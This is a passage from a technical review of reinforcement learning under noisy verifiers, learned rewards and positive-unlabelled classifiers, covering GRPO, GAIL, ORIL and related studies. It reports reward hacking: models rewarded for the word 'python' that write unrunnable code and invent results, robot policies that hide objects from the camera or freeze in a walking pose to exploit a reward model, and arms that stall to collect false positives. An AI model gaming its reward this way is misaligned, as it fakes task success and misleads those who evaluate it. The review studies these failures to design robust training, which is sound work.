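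The correction makes single runs much noisier. The corrected return of a stalling run has a standard deviation of 5.7, while the difference to be detected is 1. The estimated rates must also be very accurate when episodes are long. If the designer estimates $a$ as 0.19 instead of 0.20, stalling earns 1.41 and finishing earns 1.13, so the arm stalls again.

### A noisy judge for computer-use agents

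Labelling each run only once, at the end, prevents the false positives from accumulating. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, did this for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A vision-language model judged from the instruction and the final screenshot whether the agent had completed the task. They set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks to estimate the judge's error rates on each operating system, using correct labels, and then trained agents on either the raw judgements or the corrected rewards.

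With a separate agent for each operating system, success on the macOS benchmark rose from 8.4% before training to 14.9% with raw judgements and 20.3% with corrected ones. On Windows the figures were 33.1%, 35.7% and 44.2%, and on Linux 28.3%, 41.8% and 43.2%. A single agent trained for all three systems also did better with corrected judgements than with raw ones, but by only 1.4 to 2 points.

It isn't clear why the correction helped. With one label per run, it shifts and rescales the rewards of all runs on a system equally, which should leave the best policy almost unchanged. Discounting makes a small difference, since the raw reward is higher for an early false positive. The training algorithm may also have worked better with rewards on the new scale. Sumyk and Kosovan report one success rate per setting, with no spread across repeated training runs, so some of the gain may be chance. They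 also note that the judge's error rates may change as the agent improves and reaches new screens.

### Fresh noise and fixed noise

The derivation above assumes fresh noise, where each visit to a state draws a new error, so the errors average out over repeated visits. With fixed noise, a state gets the same wrong label every time, and more visits don't correct it.

Suppose the arm can leave the cubes in 10 finished arrangements or 1,000 unfinished ones, and the error rates are the same as before. Under fresh noise, each finished arrangement earns an average reward of 0.9 and each unfinished one earns 0.2. Under fixed noise, one finished arrangement always earns 0, and 200 unfinished ones always earn 1. If a policy reaches any of those 200, it gets the highest possible reward, and no change can raise it. Checking each arrangement once would give about the same error rates in both cases.

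A learned reward can make a random labelling error persistent. If an annotator mislabels a state by chance, a reward model that memorises the label repeats the error every time the policy visits that state. A model that smooths over many similar labelled states can average such errors out.

### Do two studies of language models conflict?

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and scores each as 1 or 0. It subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers that score above the average more likely. Subtracting the average removes the constant $a$, and each answer gets only one score, so stalling is not a problem here.

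Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this algorithm under fresh noise. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, and let $J = 1-a-b$, a quantity known as Youden's index. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong way of answering, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the noisy scores. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise only slows this down. If $J$ is negative, they take over.

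They tested this by training a model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the outcome of each check at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. These are the averages of five runs after 1,410 training steps:

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
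| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The threshold at $J = 0$ is clear. But every noisy run was still behind clean training when training stopped, so the experiment does not show that noisy training eventually catches up. The prediction also assumes no penalty for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, which is common, the final accuracy in the paper's theory depends on $J$.

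False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same $J$. The equation suggests that this is because most answers are wrong early in training, so frequent false positives raise $\sigma$. For a question that the model gets right 12.8% of the time, the equation predicts learning about 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives. Rad and colleagues instead connect the result to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict more damage from false negatives.

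In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters on fixed noise, using an answer key in which some answers were the model's own earlier mistakes. They first had to clean the noise, because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers in an earlier dataset were right. Some earlier reports that models learn well from entirely wrong answers had relied on that dataset.

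Accuracy fell at every noise level tested. Averaged over five tests, the drop from clean training grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the training answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all were wrong. With all answers wrong, accuracy fell by 11.4 points on AIME, a hard competition test, and 8.6 points on MATH-500, an easier one. In that case, the model did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

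Training with the wrong answer key gave the model an average reward 149% higher than training with correct answers, because the wrong key rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. When half the answers were wrong, a noise correction that used the true error rate didn't help consistently. Zhu and Kang also corrected a set of 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries. Human errors appeared in 62% of the examples, and models trained on the uncorrected set scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected set.

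The two studies' measurements do not conflict, since in both, every noise level lowered accuracy within the training time available. The effect of more training would differ, however. Under fresh noise, every question has the same positive $J$, so further training should help. Under a partly wrong answer key, $J$ is 1 on questions where the key is right and negative where it is wrong, because there right answers never score and some wrong ones do. If 10% of the key is wrong, the average $J$ is still high, but the equation predicts that the model will learn the wrong answers to that 10%, and learn them better with more training. The equation doesn't predict how much of this carries over to new questions.

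*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies and reaches a similar conclusion. It attributes most of the apparent contradictions in this literature to differences in the type of noise and the training set-up.

### How much noise is tolerable?

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) drew new errors each time a programming problem came up. When they inverted the scores of a whole group of answers, average validation scores stayed within a point of clean training up to a noise rate of 20%. Inverting a group exactly reverses its training signal, so on average the signal shrinks but keeps its direction. Noise applied to each answer separately did more damage. At a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole groups and 0.884 without noise.

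The title of that study is stronger than its data justify. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment could easily have missed a loss as small as Zhu and Kang's 1.5 points. Plesner and colleagues also state that their artificial noise leaves out persistent blind spots. When they replaced the program tests with a language model as judge, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with the real tests.

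Fixed noise doesn't always do noticeable damage at low rates. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a set share of the training questions had wrong labels. Qwen models on graph problems and Llama models on mathematics got worse on new problems once that share reached half. Llama's training reward was nearly the same at every noise level, which suggests the model memorised the wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which a Qwen model lost less than 4 points on MATH-500 when the rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

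Real checkers probably fall between fresh and fixed noise. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between errors on answers to the same question. This is a problem for corrections that assume independent errors, though some of the correlation may only reflect how hard the questions are. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) notes that classic corrections estimate how often each label is changed to each of the others, but open-ended questions have no fixed list of possible wrong answers.

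### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The most damaging errors reward something the policy can do on any question. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small language models to add and subtract decimals and built specific faults into the checker. Random errors, with false-positive rates of 20% or false-negative rates of 50%, mostly just slowed learning. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

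The difference came from the behaviour that accompanied each word. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly reasoned as before. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code they could not run and made up a result. Egashira and colleagues measured how much better or worse than average the answers containing a given phrase were before training. Among phrases that went with bad answers, common ones led to collapse and rare ones usually died out.

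A checker that makes fewer errors can do more harm. One faulty checker accepted answers slightly above or below the right one, and the accuracy of models trained with it levelled off too early. When the researchers changed it to accept errors in only one direction, it made fewer mistakes but the results got worse. The one-sided fault probably taught the models to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

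False negatives that followed a pattern were less harmful because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving. If the checker had rejected every answer in some area of mathematics, the model could not have avoided the rejections or learned that area.

### Noisy comparisons

Some reward learners use comparisons instead of success labels. A person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The learner then fits a reward whose differences match the log-odds of the choices. If a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the choices is reversed, a clip that would have won with probability $q$ wins with probability $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)q$. The better clip still wins more often if $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

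But the noise shrinks large differences more than small ones, which can change which policy the reward ranks highest. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the advantage of a clip that should beat a baseline 95% of the time falls from 2.94 to 1.21, while the advantage of one that should win 60% of the time falls only from 0.41 to 0.24. A policy with one large advantage should beat a policy with six small ones by 2.94 to 2.43, but under the noisy reward it loses by 1.21 to 1.45.

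RIME, a method that Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to clean up the comparisons during training. It keeps choices that are plausible under the current reward model, reverses those that strongly contradict it, and ignores the rest. This depends on wrong choices looking implausible, but if people reliably prefer clips with some irrelevant feature, the reward model can learn to reward that feature, and the wrong choices will then look plausible. Gupta and Joshi cite newer work in which this kind of noise badly hurt a leading noise-robust method in some settings, where a method with no noise handling often did better.

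### Flawed demonstrations

If a policy matches a mixture of demonstrations exactly, its return falls only in proportion to the share of bad ones. The occupancy measure of the data is the weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, and the return is linear in occupancy. Suppose 80% of the demonstrations come from a policy with a true return of 100 and 20% from one with a return of 20. A policy that matches them all earns

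$$0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 20 = 84$$

This holds for any true reward, and performance does not suddenly collapse at any threshold. But the calculation assumes that the policy matches the demonstrations perfectly. If one driver passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, a policy that averages their steering matches neither driver and hits the obstacle.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that real methods can fall far below this line. The datasets came from six simulated demonstrators, each supplying 5,000 state-action pairs from a mixture of a fully trained policy and a poor one. The share of good pairs ranged from 10% to 90% across demonstrators in the wide test, and from 5% to 15% in the low test. The table shows average true returns. A policy that matched the data perfectly would earn roughly the data's average return.

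| Task and test | Data | GAIL | RIL | Weighted GAIL | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, wide | 4,016 | 1,387 | 102 | 1,744 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah, wide | 9,989 | 3,036 | 1,632 | 4,336 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer, wide | 191 | 77 | 29 | 116 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d, wide | 3,097 | 949 | 1,187 | 665 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant, low | 1,816 | 1,440 | 2 | 972 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
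| HalfCheetah, low | 5,222 | 3,163 | 964 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer, low | 71 | 37 | 45 | 49 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d, low | 1,063 | 738 | 1,140 | 704 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

In the wide test, plain GAIL earned only 30% to 40% of the data's average return. On Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, the poor policy earned about 1,240 and the good one about 6,790, judging by the mean and spread of the data. GAIL ended up close to the poor policy even though half the data were good. The bad demonstrations explain most of the shortfall, since GAIL did well when trained on the good pairs alone. But on HalfCheetah, GAIL fell short of the mixed data's average even when trained only on good data, so part of the shortfall there comes from GAIL itself.

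Two of the other methods were designed for imperfect demonstrations. Robust imitation learning (RIL) assumes that most of the data are good, which was false in these tests. Weighted GAIL gives more weight to pairs that score highly under an early version of its classifier, so it depends on that classifier being nearly right.

Pan and colleagues' own method, LEOS-IL, uses the differences between demonstrators by training a classifier to predict which one produced each pair. If one demonstrator is better than another, pairs typical of the better one are more likely to be good. The method alternates between scoring the pairs and estimating each demonstrator's share of good pairs. It then uses the scores as a reward and keeps updating them while the policy trains.

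The method cannot identify the good group of pairs from the data alone, so it could mistake the bad group for the good one, the same kind of reversal Armstrong and Mindermann described for preferences. Pan and colleagues resolved this by asking an expert about five pairs, though one was nearly enough. Demonstrators who are all about equally bad are harder to sort. In the low test, only 43% to 79% of the pairs the method first marked as good were good, though this rose to at least 88% during policy training.

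In the wide test, LEOS-IL scored at least twice as high as any other method trained on the full data. Its learned reward is always positive, which can favour staying upright on Ant and Walker2d, but it also scored highest on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, where episodes have a fixed length. However, the tests suited the method. All six demonstrators mixed the same two policies, whereas real people make different mistakes. Pan and colleagues also used the true average for the fraction of pairs to treat as good during policy training, which a user would not normally know.

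The distinction between fresh and fixed noise also applies to wrong action labels. Yu, Han and Tsang (2024), in *USN*, consider cheap annotators who label recorded driving images with the action to take. If annotators make random mistakes but are usually right, a cloned policy that takes the most common action in each situation still drives correctly. If most of them misread a particular kind of junction, more labels only make the policy more likely to take the wrong turn there. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on simple control tasks and Atari games, earlier imitation methods performed worse than the expert under both kinds of noise, especially when the errors depended on the state.

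## What happens when unlabelled data contain hidden successes?

GAIL's classifier learns to give the policy's own successes a low score, and the problem grows as the policy improves. Some offline methods also give low scores to successes in stored recordings of mixed quality. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning is meant to correct for these hidden successes.

### What an ideal classifier would learn

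Suppose a share $\eta$ of the unlabelled states comes from behaviour like the expert's and the rest comes from failures. If $p_E$ and $p_F$ are the probabilities of a state in the expert's runs and in failed runs, its probability in the unlabelled data is

$$p_U(s) = \eta\,p_E(s) + (1-\eta)\,p_F(s)$$

A naive classifier $D$ trains on equal amounts of both kinds of data, with the label 1 for demonstrations and 0 for everything unlabelled. With unlimited data, its best possible score is

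$$D(s) = \frac{p_E(s)}{p_E(s)+p_U(s)} = \frac{p_E(s)}{(1+\eta)\,p_E(s) + (1-\eta)\,p_F(s)}$$

A state that occurs only in successful runs scores $1/(1+\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the fraction of the learner's attempts that succeed. That score is 0.99 when 1% of attempts succeed, 0.8 when 25% succeed, and 0.5 when all succeed. A state that occurs only in failures scores 0.

The order of the states doesn't change, because the score rises with $p_E/p_F$ for any $\eta$ below 1. If every state belonged only to success or only to failure, the learned reward would be the true reward multiplied by a constant, and the best policy would stay the same.

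In most tasks, successes and failures also share some states. Suppose a robot arm spends half of each demonstration reaching for a cube and half holding a finished stack, while in failed attempts it only reaches. With 25% successes in the unlabelled data, reaching scores 0.36 and a finished stack scores 0.80. With 90% successes, the scores are 0.48 and 0.53. The finished stack still scores higher, but sampling noise could easily hide such a small difference.

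Even with unlimited data, the lower scores can make a method with a fixed threshold reject real successes. If it requires a score above 0.9, it will reject every finished stack once successes exceed 11% of the unlabelled data. Unbalanced data make this worse. With 40 unlabelled states for every demonstrated one, and successes making up 25% of the unlabelled states, a classifier trained on the pooled data gives a pure success state a score of only 0.09.

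The scores can also shift the reward by a constant, which matters when a policy can end an episode. Under the reward $\log D$, each step in a pure success state earns about −0.01 when 1% of attempts succeed and −0.69 when all do. As the policy improves, it therefore gains more by ending the episode early.

### Why the classifier memorises

Overfitting is a more serious problem because it can destroy the order of the states. Suppose again that every state is purely a success or a failure. The ideal naive classifier still can't separate demonstrated successes from hidden ones, so its average loss on the two datasets adds up to

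$$\log(1+\eta) + \eta\,\log\frac{1+\eta}{\eta}$$

Without memorising the demonstrations, the lowest training loss a classifier can reach is 0.06 when 1% of the unlabelled data are successes, 0.63 at 25% and 1.39 at 100%. A large network can bring this loss to zero by memorising the demonstrations, scoring them 1 and everything else 0. The reduction in loss from memorising is therefore about 25 times as large when the unlabelled data come from a perfect policy as when they come from one that succeeds 1% of the time. Once the classifier has memorised the demonstrations, it gives a new finished stack and a dropped cube the same score of 0.

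### Correcting the loss

PU learning removes this incentive by changing the loss. If someone had labelled every state correctly, the classifier could minimise its average loss on successes and failures, weighted by their shares:

$$R(D) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log D] + (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_F[-\log(1-D)]$$

The learner has no labelled failures with which to compute the last term. But the unlabelled data are a mixture, so the average of any function $f$ over them is $\mathbb{E}_U[f] = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[f] + (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_F[f]$. Setting $f = -\log(1-D)$ and rearranging gives

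$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_F[-\log(1-D)] = \mathbb{E}_U[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log(1-D)]$$

The right-hand side contains only demonstrations and unlabelled data. Substituting it into the first equation gives the PU risk:

$$R_{PU}(D) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log D] + \mathbb{E}_U[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log(1-D)]$$

The middle term penalises high scores on all unlabelled data, including the hidden successes. The last term subtracts the hidden successes' share of that penalty, estimated from the demonstrations. This works only if the hidden successes resemble the demonstrations.

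With unlimited data and the right $\eta$, the best score is $\eta\,p_E/p_U$, the probability that an unlabelled state comes from a success. It is 1 for states that occur only in successes and 0 for states that occur only in failures. The naive score also depends only on $p_E/p_U$ and rises with it, so in this ideal case PU learning and the naive classifier rank states in the same order. PU learning still helps because its ideal classifier no longer has a large loss that memorising could avoid.

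With limited data, however, a large network can exploit the subtraction. Suppose $\eta = 0.25$ and the network scores every demonstrated state 0.999 and every unlabelled state 0.001. The estimated loss on failures is then $0.001 - 0.25 \times 6.9$, or about −1.7, although a real loss can't be negative. More extreme scores would lower it without limit. Kiryo and colleagues fixed this in 2017 with a floor:

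$$R_{nn}(D) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log D] + \max\big(-\beta,\; \mathbb{E}_U[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log(1-D)]\big)$$

The tolerance $\beta$, which is zero or slightly above, allows for estimates that fall below zero by chance on small batches of data. When the estimate drops below the floor, the training algorithm takes a step that raises it, which partly undoes the memorising.

In the 2019 version of Xu and Denil's paper, the formula for implementing this with GAIL mistakenly swaps the expert's and the learner's data inside the maximum. The 2020 conference version has the correct formula.

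### A walker, a banana and two cubes

Xu and Denil tested this correction on three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a toy banana with a robot arm, and stacking a red cube on a blue one. The demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward, with 50 runs each for walking and lifting, and 200 for stacking. The classifiers received only small camera images, but the policies received exact positions and joint angles. This made the policies easier to train, so differences in the results come mostly from the reward.

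On the walker, plain GAIL and the PU version both came close to the expert. On lifting, GAIL without image augmentation (random changes to the images that make them harder to memorise) overfitted from the start, and the policy learned nothing. Augmentation made GAIL work, but the PU version learned faster and came close to the expert. On stacking, GAIL's classifier began to overfit after 10 million steps of practice. The PU version reached a much higher peak than GAIL but stayed below the expert.

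The classifiers' scores on lifting help explain the difference. Both classifiers recognised nearly all the failures that Xu and Denil had set aside. But GAIL's classifier increasingly rejected held-out demonstrations, while the PU classifier recognised all of them throughout.

The PU classifier also marked a growing share of the learner's attempts as successes, and by the end this share matched the class prior, which Xu and Denil had set to 0.5. The match is only weak evidence that the classifier was right, though they treat it as a sign of this. The ideal score $\eta\,p_E/p_U$ always averages $\eta$ over the unlabelled data, so the loss pushes the average score towards the assumed prior even when that prior is too low.

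In the conference version, Xu and Denil add that the PU version of GAIL still overfits somewhat. On both arm tasks, its performance levelled off and eventually declined. They suspect this is because the data keep changing as the policy learns, whereas Kiryo and colleagues had shown that the method works on a fixed dataset.

### Policies that hid from the camera

Xu and Denil also used PU learning against the opposite error, a fixed learned reward that is too high in unfamiliar states. They trained their reward models on reward-labelled runs from every stage of an expert's training. The policies for all three tasks exploited these models. The stacking arm hid the objects from the camera, the walker struck a walking pose and stood still, and the lifting arm dropped the banana and moved its gripper out of the camera's view.

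A common defence is to train several reward models from different random starting points and use the lowest of their predictions. This ensemble beat the single model on the walker task at first, but its policy soon deteriorated. It did no better than the single model on the lifting task. Taking the lowest prediction helps only where the models disagree, and models trained on the same data can all be wrong about the same unfamiliar image.

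Xu and Denil's alternative adds a classifier that predicts whether the reward model is reliable in a given state. The positive examples are the states with reward labels, where the model's accuracy can be checked, and the unlabelled examples are the states the policy visits. If the classifier's score is 0.5 or lower, the policy gets a reward of zero. A good policy visits many familiar states, so treating all of its states as unreliable would repeat the mistake made in GAIL. When Xu and Denil tried this, the classifier overfitted and performance on both arm tasks declined after an initial improvement. With the non-negative PU loss, the policies did about as well on lifting as those trained on the true reward, and they learned to stack optimally.

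In another lifting test, the other objects on the table were cubes in the training data and longer blocks where the policy practised. A plain classifier can separate the two sources perfectly by the shape of these objects, without using the banana at all. The PU versions beat their plain counterparts, and the PU-corrected reward model stayed near the optimum. The derivation doesn't cover this case, because no hidden success looked exactly like a demonstration. The floor probably explains the result, since a classifier that separates the sources perfectly drives the estimated loss on failures far below zero, which triggers the correction.

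### Learning from a stored pile of attempts

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to stored data. Its method, Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning (ORIL), trains a reward model to distinguish demonstrations from unlabelled episodes and uses it to assign a reward to every state. It then trains a policy with critic-regularised regression, an offline algorithm that copies only the recorded actions it estimates to be better than the policy's own.

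For each of four tasks with a simulated arm, they had 8,000 episodes, about 25% of them successful by their account. Each successful episode had a one-in-sixteen chance of becoming a demonstration, so there were about fifteen hidden successes for every known one. These are the average returns on two of the tasks:

| Training method | Slide | Stack Banana |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning all the data | 103 | 210 |
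| Cloning the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Offline training, flat labels | 58 | 208 |
| Offline training, plain reward model | 173 | 232 |
| Offline training, PU reward model | 214 | 257 |
| Offline training, true reward | 312 | 300 |

Flat labels give a reward of 1 to every state in a demonstration and 0 to every other state, as a reward model that had memorised its training data would. On Slide they did much worse than cloning the demonstrations. The plain reward model did much better than flat labels, partly because Żołna and colleagues augmented its images and trained it on only half of the unlabelled data, but it still scored slightly below cloning on Slide. Offline training clearly beat cloning only with the PU loss. On Slide, ORIL earned 31% less than training on the true reward, although Żołna and colleagues describe the two as close.

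Another way to stop the classifier from memorising is to penalise it for telling the two sources apart in the first ten frames of an episode, before anything relevant to the task has happened. This worked about as well as the first method on Slide, scoring 224, but scored only 178 on Stack Banana. With three training runs per method and a spread of 13 to 19 points on Slide, the data don't show which method is better on that task.

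Another test doubled the size of four datasets by adding episodes from poor policies. ORIL's score rose by 1% on Walker Walk, where cloning all the data lost 37%, and by 10% on a finger task. Its score fell by 27% on Humanoid Run and by 13% on a swimming task, where cloning lost 23%. So the learned reward often keeps bad data from harming the policy, but not always.

### Labelling everything zero

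Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested a much cruder approach in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that a small part of the dataset carried true rewards, gave every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, zero, and trained offline on all the data. On simulated locomotion, navigation and manipulation tasks, this often matched or beat methods that learned a reward for the unlabelled part.

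Let $f(s,a)$ be the share of records for a state and action that carry a true reward. When the unlabelled records are given a reward of zero, the average reward becomes $f(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. If annotators labelled a random 10% of all records, $f$ is 0.1 everywhere, so every reward shrinks to a tenth of its true size and the best policy doesn't change. But suppose a neat stack is worth 1 and a crooked one 0.6, and annotators labelled 10% of the neat stacks and 50% of the crooked ones. The average rewards are then 0.1 for neat stacks and 0.3 for crooked ones, so the policy learns to stack crookedly.

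In their main theorem, Yu and colleagues compare this bias with sampling error. The learner can use unlabelled data to learn how the world responds to its actions, so adding them reduces the sampling error even when their rewards are wrong. In the bound, the bias grows in proportion to the effective length of the task, $1/(1-\gamma)$, while the sampling error grows with the square of that length. Zero labels should therefore help most on long tasks with little labelled data and a lot of unlabelled data. In the case they analyse, though, the combined data must exceed the labelled data by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

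The method also works when the labelled data are good and the unlabelled data are mediocre, because zero is nearly the right reward for them. It does badly when there isn't much more unlabelled than labelled data, since the reduction in sampling error may not make up for the bias. Reweighting reduces the bias by giving more weight to unlabelled steps for which the offline algorithm estimates a high value.

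The success of zero labels is consistent with the failure of flat labels on Slide. Yu and colleagues kept the true rewards on the labelled data, so the learner still had information about which steps matter. Flat labels reward every step of a demonstration equally, including the reaching motions that also occur in failed attempts.

### What newer methods change

Xu and Denil's experiments date from 2019 and ORIL from 2020, and ORIL has done less well in later tests with other data. In *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024), Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues tested several methods on five demonstrations and about 1,000 random runs, with up to five expert runs hidden among them. On the one-legged Hopper, ORIL scored 12 on a scale where the expert scores about 100, while cloning the five demonstrations scored 67.

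Their own method, ROIDA, uses a PU classifier to find good steps to clone. It also learns long-term values from the remaining steps, so that the policy can find its way back to states the expert visited. ROIDA averaged 87 on Hopper. To isolate the effect of PU learning, they replaced it with a plain classifier on four locomotion tasks. These are the averages over the four:

| Hidden expert runs | PU classifier | Plain classifier |
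|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| 3 | 72.9 | 68.0 |
| 5 | 74.7 | 68.3 |

PU learning made little difference when the data held no hidden successes, but its advantage over the plain classifier grew as Ghosh and colleagues added them. With the plain classifier, the policy gained nothing from the extra expert data. The same pattern appeared on all four tasks, although the difference on any one task was often smaller than the spread between training runs.

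On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the score was 24.7 with PU learning and 16.7 without it. The size of this gap is puzzling because the five hidden expert runs made up only 0.5% of the unlabelled steps. Even without PU learning, an ideal classifier trained on balanced data would score those steps about 0.995, so memorisation, unbalanced data or chance must explain most of the difference.

Other recent methods add examples of behaviour to avoid. Xu and Denil had already derived a loss for this case but left it untested. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, combine a small good dataset, a small bad one and a large unlabelled one. Their method, ContraDICE, compares how often a step occurs in the good data, and how often it occurs in the bad data, with how often it occurs in the good and unlabelled data together. If $w_G$ and $w_B$ are these two ratios,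 the method in effect rewards

$$\log w_G(s,a) - \alpha\,\log w_B(s,a)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the policy avoids the bad behaviour. The method estimates each ratio with a classifier that uses the combined data as its negative class. This is legitimate here because the method needs only the ratio, $D/(1-D)$, rather than a verdict on whether a state is a success. The objective stays convex, which makes it much easier to optimise, as long as $\alpha$ is at most 1.

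Hoang and colleagues tested this on 18 datasets. For the locomotion tasks, they used one good run, ten bad runs and a large pool of random or mediocre behaviour with 30 expert runs hidden in it. ContraDICE averaged 94.1 across all 18 datasets with the bad demonstrations and 78.8 without them. But bad demonstrations don't help every algorithm. A simple adaptation of an older classifier-based method used the same three kinds of data and averaged only 9.2. The test also suited ContraDICE because the bad runs came from the same source as most of the unlabelled pool, so they showed exactly the kind of behaviour the policy had to avoid. *OSIL* (2026) applies a related idea to safety by inferring what is unsafe from trajectories that people did not prefer.

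*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (Yoon and Seo, 2026) addresses the shortage of expert data instead. A classifier trained on very few demonstrations and a million unlabelled steps tends to be biased and unstable early in training. Yoon and Seo therefore estimate separately how likely each step is under the two datasets, and pull the classifier's score towards the ratio those estimates imply. They then train the policy to clone each step with a weight of $D/(1-D)$. With strong noise added to the robot's observations, their method scored 62 on Hopper, while cloning the expert scored 10. But the other methods in this test did not use the unlabelled data, so the result doesn't show that their correction works better than PU learning.

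*Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (Yang and Pajarinen, 2025) applies PU learning to a related problem, training a robot offline to reach many different goals. The positive examples are goals that a recorded run later reached. The unlabelled examples are random pairings of states and goals, since only some of those goals are reachable. Training more often on goals classified as reachable improved performance on one hand-manipulation task by nearly 50%.

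### Choosing the class prior

PU learning needs a value for the class prior $\eta$, and nobody has a reliable way to choose it. Xu and Denil got the best results for lifting at 0.5. The classifier tended to label everything a failure at lower values and everything a success at higher ones. But they used 0.25 for the walker with GAIL and 0.7 for stacking. Choosing the value by the policy's performance would require the true reward.

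Both kinds of error follow from the loss. If the assumed prior $\eta'$ is below the true prior $\eta$, the ideal score of a pure success is $\eta'/\eta$, so assuming 0.25 when the true prior is 0.5 halves the score. If the assumed prior is too high, the subtraction removes more than the hidden successes contributed. The classifier can then satisfy the floor by giving the expert's states scores very close to 1, and the loss no longer pushes it to reject failures.

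A prior that is too high can still work. Żołna and colleagues used 0.5 throughout. In their tests with added poor episodes, roughly 18% of the unlabelled episodes were successes at first and 9% after the doubling. The true share is unclear for the arm tasks. If each success had a one-in-sixteen chance of selection, the printed numbers of demonstrations imply that 32% to 60% of episodes succeeded, rather than 25%. Ghosh and colleagues also used 0.5, although expert steps made up between 1% and 19% of their Hopper data. When they tried 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the average scores were 89.9, 86.6 and 84.6. The value closest to the true share did best, but the differences are well within the spread between training runs. Limits on the classifier's scores and the order in which it learns probably prevent the worst outcomes.

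The demonstrations and the unlabelled data don't determine the prior by themselves. Any prior below the true one fits equally well, because counting some of the hidden successes as failures gives the same mixture. The data give only an upper limit, the smallest value of $p_U/p_E$ over all states. For the arm that reaches and stacks, this limit is 0.25, which is also the true share of successes. If failed attempts also spend a tenth of their time holding a finished stack before knocking it over, the limit rises to 0.4, although the true share is still 0.25. Methods that estimate the prior therefore have to assume that some states occur in successes and almost never in failures.

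A little extra information from people helps estimate the share of successes in the unlabelled data. If someone watched 100 randomly chosen attempts and 25 succeeded, the estimate would be 25%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Pan and colleagues describe an earlier method, called vaguely pairwise imitation learning, in which annotators compare two demonstrations only when their quality differs substantially. The method estimates the proportions of the mixture from these comparisons.

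Methods based on the ratio $p_E/p_U$ don't need the prior. The logarithm of the ideal PU score is $\log\eta + \log(p_E/p_U)$, so with a logarithmic reward and unlimited data, the prior adds the same constant at every step. The constant matters only when a policy can end an episode, in which case the designer still has to choose the reward's zero point.

When a policy learns by practising, even a perfect estimate of the prior soon goes out of date. The share of successes among its attempts may rise from near zero to near one, while its stored data still include many early failures. Xu and Denil kept the prior fixed and suggested a schedule or a running estimate as future work. A running estimate is risky because it would depend on the same classifier it is meant to correct. If the classifier began to reject successes, the estimated prior would fall, and the classifier would then reject more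 of them.

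## Why can offline training succeed with a wrong reward?

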